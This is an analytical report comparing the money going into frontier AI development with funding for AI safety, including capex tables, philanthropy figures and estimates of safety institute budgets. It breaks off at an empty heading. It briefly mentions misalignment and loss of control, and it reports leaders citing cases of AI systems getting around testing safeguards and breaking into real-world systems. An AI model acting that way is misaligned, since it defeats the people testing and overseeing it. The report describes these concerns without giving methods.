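# Can the public and government response to AI risk match the investment in AI development?

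## What the question means and who is involved

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and by extension to the few companies that build them. Those companies, their investors and a number of states spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making the models more powerful. Work on the models' dangers receives a small fraction of that, and governments have few binding ways to hold a model back. Some national leaders, and some of the companies' own executives, think AI is advancing faster than the means to control it. The US administration mostly wants American companies to keep their lead. Whether the response can match the investment depends partly on the facts and partly on what "match" means.

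### Frontier AI and its dangers

A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, from writing software to answering a chemistry question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, describes how developers make one. They pass very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units each time the output is wrong. The network gradually picks up patterns that no engineer wrote into it. As a result, even the developers poorly understand how the model works inside, and good behaviour in tests before release is an unreliable guide to behaviour afterwards.

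Training on this scale takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies need to train and run AI models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a large part of why so few firms do it.

What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that equal or surpass the most advanced of the day, together with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors ranging from Huawei to the University of Cambridge, uses a broader definition. It also covers agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little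 human help), groups of agents, and robots, and sets no threshold of size or training compute. Defining frontier AI by capability keeps the definition current but leaves regulators with nothing simple to measure.

Capability research aims to make AI models more powerful. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides safety research mainly into assessing risks, designing trustworthy systems and keeping control of them once they run. Because capability and safety research are defined by their aims, the same work can count as both. For example, a method that stops a model from inventing facts makes the model safer and also easier to sell. This overlap makes safety spending hard to count.

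The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

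Nobody intends the harm in an accident. For example, a model might give bad medical advice or write faulty code that ends up in a power grid. Agents make accidents worse because they act on their own and leave people less time to step in.

Loss of control is the strangest of the three and the hardest to assess. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The usual explanation of how this could happen is misalignment, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes as a system pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted, even though its developers meant well. Grey and Segerie classify risks slightly differently from this report. They treat accidents as aggravating every other risk, and they add systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or concentrated power, which can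 arise without any single system misbehaving.

People who have studied these dangers disagree about their size, especially for the most severe ones. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and existential when humanity could never recover from it. Some researchers would put preventing existential risks first even if the odds are low, because no one could learn from the mistake. Others would rather spend the effort on harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. In September 2026, 22 national leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, and pointed to recent cases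 of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. Such a break-in is not yet loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it, but it is much closer than a problem seen only in the laboratory. In November, the World Internet Conference still ranked crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and considered the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe not well enough understood.

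An AI catastrophe has no precedent, so past records cannot settle the matter. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave its people exposed.

### Who can do what

The AI companies have the most direct power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Any of them could stop its own work tomorrow, but it couldn't make the others stop. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that an agreement to slow down reduces risk very little if one major developer stays outside it.

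The developers get their compute from chip designers, above all Nvidia, and from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which own the data centres. These suppliers could ration what they sell or attach conditions to it, and investors could do the same with their money. But both groups earn more when development goes faster, so neither has much reason to do so.

National governments can pass laws, require licences, levy taxes, pay for research and control exports. They can also restrict compute when they want to. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence. The Commerce Department had also just moved to limit Chinese firms' use of better chips in data centres abroad. Those controls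 are meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, and they do not slow the American companies down. According to Leicht and Singer, a government that wanted a slower pace would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation between competitors and then write the industry's agreement into law so that no company could defect from it.

Several governments have also set up an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The British government told Parliament in late 2023 that it had launched the world's first. These institutes produce knowledge, but a company or a minister still has to act on anything alarming they find. Public preparation for that step is weak. When the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, it found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, compliance checks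 and accountability. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Philanthropic funders pay for research and advocacy that neither companies nor states would support, and they can move quickly, but they cannot impose rules on anyone. Voters can reward or punish politicians for what they do about AI but have no direct control over AI laboratories. International bodies can gather evidence, as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI does, and host negotiations, but they have only the authority that states give them. The leaders who signed the September call asked UN members to explore a new institution, which does not yet exist. It could set standards, make verification possible (parties to an agreement checking that the others are keeping it), and call states together when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

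Most of the actors who could slow AI development soonest profit from it or fear losing a race.

### Three meanings of "match"

People who ask whether the response can match the investment may be asking any of three different questions. The first is whether safety can get resources comparable to those of AI development. The second is whether safety can get as much money as the size of the risk justifies, regardless of how much development gets. The third is whether institutions can slow or stop dangerous development before the harm occurs.

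An invented case shows the difference between equal money, enough money and restraint in time. Suppose a country's chemical industry spends $100 billion a year, and its inspectorate has a budget of $50 million, one two-thousandth of that. If the law lets inspectors shut any plant that fails a test, and they get there before an explosion, the country has restrained the industry in time for very little money. Now suppose the country instead spends $100 billion a year on an institute that studies chemical accidents, whose findings no plant manager has to follow. That spending equals the industry's, but it may restrain nobody. Whether either budget is enough depends on what the plants make, and $50 million might already be too much if they make table salt.

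The meanings overlap because restraint will need some money, though not necessarily as much as development gets. Inspectors have to know what to look for, and someone has to pay for the research. Much of that knowledge is a century old for chemicals, but a large part of it does not exist for frontier AI.

### Why markets supply too little safety

The standard reason to expect a shortfall is what economists call an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others and does not pay. A factory owner who empties waste into a river, for example, pollutes more than if he had to pay for the harm to people downstream.

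In a made-up example, an AI company's new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would do $20 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $200 million. A further round of testing would cost $30 million and halve the chance of an accident, which saves $100 million on average. The testing is therefore well worth its cost to society. But if the company would bear only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected saving is $10 million, and it would lose $20 million by testing. A company that looks only at profit will release the model without the further testing.

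A second problem is that much safety research is a public good, meaning that people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose the $30 million would buy a testing method that any developer could copy, and that five companies would each save $10 million by using it. Together they would gain $50 million, more than the method costs, but no company would gain enough to pay for it alone, and each would do best if another paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI in particular. Safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, so private firms probably undersupply it. This is the usual argument for public grants.

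*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several rival firms that build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because others receive part of the benefit. The rival firms, however, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so competition does not always work against safety. The risks considered are everyday ones, such as toxic output and misinformation.

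*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a disaster that strikes developers along with everyone else, whereas the owner of a polluting factory can live upstream. Developers then have a selfish reason for caution, but it is weak if they weigh only their own share of a loss that falls on billions of people. Externalities and public goods are therefore good grounds to expect too little safety work, but they do not show how large the shortfall is.

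### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Governments took up frontier AI as a subject in its own right at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that it could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Further summits met in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in India in early 2026. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On the weekend of 12 September the heads of several AI companies called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of the frontier short of a general halt. Leicht and Singer reported that Beijing rejected the idea and Trump showed no interest. The September call by 22 leaders and ministers came on the 21st, with signatories from 20 countries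 and the European Commission but none from the United States or China. Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). At Shenzhen on 19 November Trump spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), although Bessent said the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

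## How money flows into AI development

Money for frontier AI moves in a cycle. A company sells access to its models, and investors value the company based on those sales and the much larger sales they expect. A high valuation makes it easy to raise capital, which pays for compute. Researchers use the compute to build stronger models, which attract new customers. Josh You and Lynette Bye call this the "compute feedback loop" in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Because investors pay for expected sales, a company can repeat the cycle several times before it makes a profit.

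### From sales to stronger models

The sales are real and growing very fast. You and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, measure them by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July. Together, the two run rates equal about a thousandth of the world economy.

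Anthropic's growth has slowed since then. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the three months to September, up 47% on the previous quarter, compared with 144% growth the quarter before. Costs rose faster than sales, turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company mainly attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares.

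OpenAI has lost much more on its operations. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute at the time.

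Investors cover losses like these because of what they expect the companies to become. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they have to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed for its listing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust appoints a majority of the board. New shareholders therefore could not vote the management out for slowing down. They could still sell their shares, and if that lowered the share price, raising more capital would become more expensive.

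Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. OpenAI's compute plans totaled $750 billion in September, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

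In the last step, compute becomes better models. Part of it goes into training, where a bigger run on more data generally gives a stronger model. Much of the rest goes into experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for these, in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a company doubles both its compute and its research labour, progress doubles. If it quadruples its compute and hires nobody, progress rises by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. The exponents are rough, but the formula shows why researchers want more chips and why chips alone give diminishing returns. AI models now do some of the research labour too, so compute increasingly supplies both inputs. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan: the company tells investors that it will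 lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve AI.

### What the cloud companies spend

A few very large cloud companies own most of the data centres, so their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) is the best single measure of the investment. The asset manager Vanguard puts it at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure must be partly a forecast, because the year is not over.

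Company results broadly support the series. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the third-quarter reports of the four biggest spenders:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
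| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

For 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) gives a four-company total of $410 billion, very close to Vanguard's. The 2026 figures differ by $37–57 billion, perhaps because one includes a fifth company. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) reports that five companies spent $330 billion in the first half of the year, while Fitzgerald's four spent about $305 billion. Over a full year, that $25 billion gap would grow to about $50 billion, which roughly matches the difference. For the four companies alone, $720–740 billion is the better figure, though they would have to spend at least $205 billion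 in the last quarter to reach it.

These forecasts, all made during the AI boom, point to higher spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely "barring some serious 'pacing'". Mills cites a Goldman Sachs projection that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, nearly twice what the four plan for 2026. Vanguard's forecasts for the cloud companies are lower, at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

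Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to these totals would count spending on the same chips twice. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion, and Google will use some of that money to pay for its own data centres.

Computing power grows faster than spending because each generation of chips does more per dollar. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

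### How much of this is capability research

The capital expenditure figures cover more than AI. Amazon's include warehouses and delivery equipment, and only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter spending went to its cloud division, which also runs ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet, by contrast, said that the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. AI probably accounts for well over half of the four companies' total, but the exact share can't be calculated from their results.

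Much of the AI share goes to serving customers rather than building the next model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers divide their compute between research and serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

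If the leading developers use half of the world's AI compute and two-thirds of that goes to research, then frontier research takes about a third of the total. A third of $730 billion is very roughly $240 billion. The true figure for 2026 could well be lower, because part of the $730 billion has nothing to do with AI and because research and development includes safety research. It could also be higher if the leading developers' share has grown since 2025, which is likely. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Comparing safety spending with all $730 billion therefore exaggerates the gap, perhaps threefold.

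### Governments that want to win

Governments also fund AI, and their reasons for promoting it don't depend on short-term profits. In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories. In July 2025, the Trump administration released an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026, while the companies' executives were asking for a slower pace.

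In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the government started the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The European Commission said in February 2025 that it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres, though it expected private investors to supply most of the money. In the Gulf, oil wealth pays for data centres and stakes in American companies. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, and the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

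Most of these sums are small next to private investment. The four American defence contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, which Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend in about eight hours. The American chip grants, spread over years, are half of what Amazon spent in one quarter. Europe's €200 billion is larger, but it is mostly private money that Europe hopes to attract. Governments probably do more for AI through permits, land, energy policy and trade deals than through subsidies.

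### Compared with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Large technical efforts are usually compared with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Dollar totals from the 1940s and 1960s mean little today, so it is better to measure each project's peak annual spending as a share of the American economy at the time.

- **Manhattan Project:** about $0.9 billion out of a gross domestic product (GDP) of about $220 billion, or 0.4%.
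- **Apollo, in 1966:** about $3 billion out of about $815 billion, or 0.4%.
- **The four cloud companies, in 2026:** about $730 billion out of roughly $32 trillion, or 2.3%.

As a share of GDP, the AI build-out is nearly six times as large as either project at its peak. Frontier research alone, at roughly $240 billion, would be about 0.75% of GDP, almost twice either project's peak share. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) describes how unusual it is for a handful of companies to spend enough to move the GDP of a country as large as the United States.

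The comparison with earlier projects such as Apollo is useful only for scale. Part of the AI money goes to chipmakers abroad, and private owners expect to earn it back from customers. The earlier projects also each had a single funder. Congress could shrink Apollo by cutting its budget, and did so before the first landing, but no single body can shrink AI investment that way.

### Where the cycle could weaken by itself

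Construction is one weak point. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, grid connections can take years, and local opposition can stop a project. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

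Memory chips are also scarce, which makes the spending figures harder to interpret. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) describes companies raising their spending plans because of the shortage. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory prices. Capital expenditure can therefore rise in a year when companies get less new compute than they had planned.

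Finance looks more strained than it did a year ago. The four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell to $62 billion over the last twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. At Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, they will have to borrow much more or run down their savings. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) nevertheless uses Anthropic's build-out to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

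A market fall is harder to predict. In late October Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in a day, the worst one-day fall in the company's history, erasing $500 billion of value. Alphabet left its 2026 spending plan unchanged and still expected to spend significantly more in 2027, but it has a huge advertising business to support it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised or planned to spend many times what they earn, and a long slump would hurt them much more.

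Even without a slump, the leading developers cannot keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total supply grows. They have done so until now partly by taking a larger share of that supply. Once their share is large enough, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production, which could slow them down.

A slump would probably delay some dangerous capabilities, and the extra time could be valuable. But it would come when investors lost confidence, which has no particular connection with when a model becomes dangerous. It also would not undo what companies have already built. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and a bankrupt company's creditors would sell its chips, perhaps at a price that a less careful developer could afford. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for a while, according to You and Bye, because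 so many people have yet to adopt the existing models. A company short of cash would also have good reason to cut research that brings in no sales, including much safety research. And a government that believes it is in a race might pay for the next model itself.

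## How much money and how many people go to AI safety

No one tracks total spending on AI safety, so getting a total means adding up what philanthropists, government institutes, AI companies and universities each spend. Philanthropists and governments publish enough for a rough figure, but the companies, which may well spend the most, publish very little.

### Philanthropy

The main philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1.8 billion in 2026, going by public grant records and the funders' announcements. The money pays for research, policy work, advocacy and training.

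| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Full-time staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Five smaller funds | about 20 | about 30 | 6 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,780 | about 110 |

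Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public grants alone made up over 70% of the 2025 total.

The 2026 figures are less certain. Longview advises wealthy donors, and its $350 million is an estimate made by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and $250 million is a guess at the part that concerns AI risks. Some of that $250 million will go to biosecurity and to AI's effects on young people, which are not safety research in the sense used here. A little money is also counted twice, because some funders give to others on the list. But even if Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give half the amounts shown, the total is still about $1.5 billion.

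Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of these donors who studies tech culture, has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Fortune (2025) reported her total as more than $1 billion. In October 2026 her figure was $2.9 billion, which includes both past and projected money. The two yearly totals in the table already add up to $2.3 billion, and Open Philanthropy alone had given about $300 million by 2023, so $2.9 billion is believable as a running total but much too high for a yearly budget.

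The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claims in a report that a network around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s account of that report deceptive. The sum is hard to reconcile with the grant records unless it includes the donors' other causes, such as global health. Only about 12% of the $2.6 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away by 2023 went to AI safety.

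### Government institutes

Of the AI safety institutes whose budgets are public, Britain's is the best funded. The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year (about $89 million) and has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

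Some reports put the institute's funding at £360 million. That is about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it is almost certainly a multi-year total, perhaps including the new £120 million.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Congress provided $10 million and the rest comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimated the cost of each task that the administration's AI plan gives CAISI, including staff, compute and contractors. A minimal version would cost $26 million a year, and doing everything would cost $84 million, about what the four biggest cloud companies spend on data centres and equipment in an hour. If the United States spent the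 same fraction of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on its counterpart, CAISI would get $850 million.

Members of both parties support more money for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who asked him about it, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed that annual amount for 2027 to 2029 in a discussion draft of a bill (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Even if the bill passes, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

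The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it is harder to compare because many of them promote the use of AI or apply the EU's AI Act, and only some do the kind of testing that the British institute does. The British and American institutes together have a little over $100 million a year.

### Inside the companies

Safety and capability work overlap, so any count of a company's safety staff depends on which jobs it includes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at the generative AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats about 300. In 2023, outside estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined ranged from 20 to 80 people, so the teams have probably grown several-fold, though the companies have grown enormously too.

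If each of 300 people costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, which is a guess, the companies spend $300 million a year on safety staff. That is much less than philanthropists give, but it leaves out compute, which could easily cost more than the staff.

Roughly $6 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Safety researchers' share was worth $60 million if they used 1% of that compute, and $900 million if they used 15%. The higher figure is half of what all philanthropic funders of AI safety together will give in 2026. Outsiders can't rule out either figure, because the leading companies do not publish how much of their research compute goes to safety.

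In the best-known promise of a fixed share, OpenAI said in July 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later. A disclosed share is therefore useful only if someone outside the company can check it.

### Universities

The philanthropic total already includes much of the funding for academic safety research, because the same few funders pay for it. Estimates of what universities added in 2023 ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much research on related subjects, such as making models more reliable, each estimate included.

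Public grants that are clearly for AI safety are small. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy. The UK government launched a fund of over £15 million in July 2025 for research on preventing misalignment. An earlier UK programme offered outside researchers £5 million for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems. The AI Security Institute runs both UK programmes, so adding them to its budget could count the same money twice.

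Larger public programmes don't separate safety spending from other AI spending. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030. "Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of its six priorities, according to SME Web's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion*. An equal sixth would be about £67 million a year, as much as the institute gets, but the money may not be split equally, and "responsible" AI covers much besides preventing serious harm.

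Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022. This is far larger than safety's share of spending on AI, partly because papers cost much less than data centres and partly because the Observatory defines safety broadly.

### What the ratio is

The simplest comparison divides the capital expenditure of the big cloud companies, using Vanguard's figures, by philanthropic safety funding:

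- **2025:** $416 billion ÷ $0.55 billion ≈ 750
- **2026:** $777 billion ÷ $1.78 billion ≈ 440

With the lower figure of about $730 billion for the four biggest companies, the 2026 ratio is about 410. With either figure, safety funding is growing faster than investment in development. It more than tripled in a year, while capital expenditure rose by 87%. But the dollar gap still grew from about $415 billion to about $775 billion, because safety funding started from a much smaller base.

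These ratios compare unlike things, because capital expenditure covers much more than capability research, while the safety figure leaves out governments and companies. Other choices give very different results for 2026:

| Money for development | Money for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure ($777 billion) | Philanthropy ($1.78 billion) | 440 |
| All capital expenditure ($777 billion) | Philanthropy, the two institutes and 300 company staff ($2.2 billion) | 360 |
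| Frontier research ($240 billion) | Philanthropy ($1.78 billion) | 135 |
| Frontier research ($240 billion) | Philanthropy, the two institutes and 300 company staff ($2.2 billion) | 110 |
| Frontier research minus 1% for safety ($238 billion) | Philanthropy, the two institutes and that 1% ($4.3 billion) | 55 |
| Frontier research minus 5% for safety ($228 billion) | Philanthropy, the two institutes and that 5% ($13.9 billion) | 16 |

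The $240 billion is the rough estimate of the leading developers' research spending from the previous section, and the 1% and 5% are only examples. Moving from 1% to 5% changes the ratio more than threefold, so disclosure by the companies would improve the estimate more than any further work on grant records. There could also be an error in the other direction. If only half of the philanthropic money pays for research, counting only research on both sides raises the 135 to 270.

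For research alone, a ratio of about 100 to one seems the most reasonable estimate, though it could be much higher or lower. I would not put much weight on the second digit of any of these numbers.

People often say that AI development gets 1,000 or 10,000 times as much money as AI safety, usually without giving the two amounts. The best test is to work out which amounts would produce these ratios. A ratio of 1,000 to one was plausible a few years ago. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10–50 million a year, so the ratio required $10–50 billion for AI development, which is a fair guess for that time. The ratio is still not far off for 2025 if one counts all capital expenditure as development and only philanthropy as safety spending, but for 2026 it is more than double what it should be.

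A ratio of 10,000 to one would put world spending on AI safety in 2026 at about $78 million, less than the British institute's budget. A ratio that high fits only when the safety figure is public money. Computer Weekly reports that the peer Mike Dixon, questioning the British government's spending on technology, put the leading companies' spending this year at about £500 billion, which is about 7,600 times the institute's £66 million. All cloud capital expenditure is about 52,000 times CAISI's $15 million.

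Philanthropy could not plausibly grow enough to match investment in AI development. Americans gave about $590 billion to charities of every kind in 2024, and matching the cloud companies' spending would take more than that.

### Who would do the work

Funding for AI safety can grow faster than the number of people able to use it. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's size, counted about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that cost, the philanthropic money expected in 2026 could employ about 5,000 people, and companies and governments already pay many of the 1,100.

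The comparison is crude, since grants also pay for compute and office space, but it suggests that the field will struggle to spend a tripled budget well on salaries alone. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced plans in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train over 20 fellows annually. Doubling in a year is fast for a research group, and new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them.

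Pay makes hiring harder for governments. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale. In 2023, an outside estimate put the median salary of Anthropic's safety researchers at $360,000. IFP says that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers above the normal cap to compete.

Some people in the field conclude that talent is scarcer than money. Others reply that talent is often scarce because nobody paid for training places three years earlier. Both can be true, because funding takes longer to produce some resources than others. A grant made today can provide compute this month, a new employee this year and an experienced research leader perhaps in five years. AI models that do part of the research may shorten some of these delays. They would also make compute a larger part of the cost of safety research, and AI companies have far more compute than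 anyone else.

Grantmakers are even scarcer. The funders in the table have about 110 full-time staff working on AI safety, so each person would have to give out about $16 million in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation, the figure would be $125 million per person. A funder can cope by making larger grants to organisations it already knows, but that does little for new groups with unfamiliar ideas. Manifund, one of the smaller funds, instead lets selected individuals award money on their own judgement. It made 234 grants in 2025 with one full-time employee, but they totalled only $6 million.

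### Where the donors' money comes from

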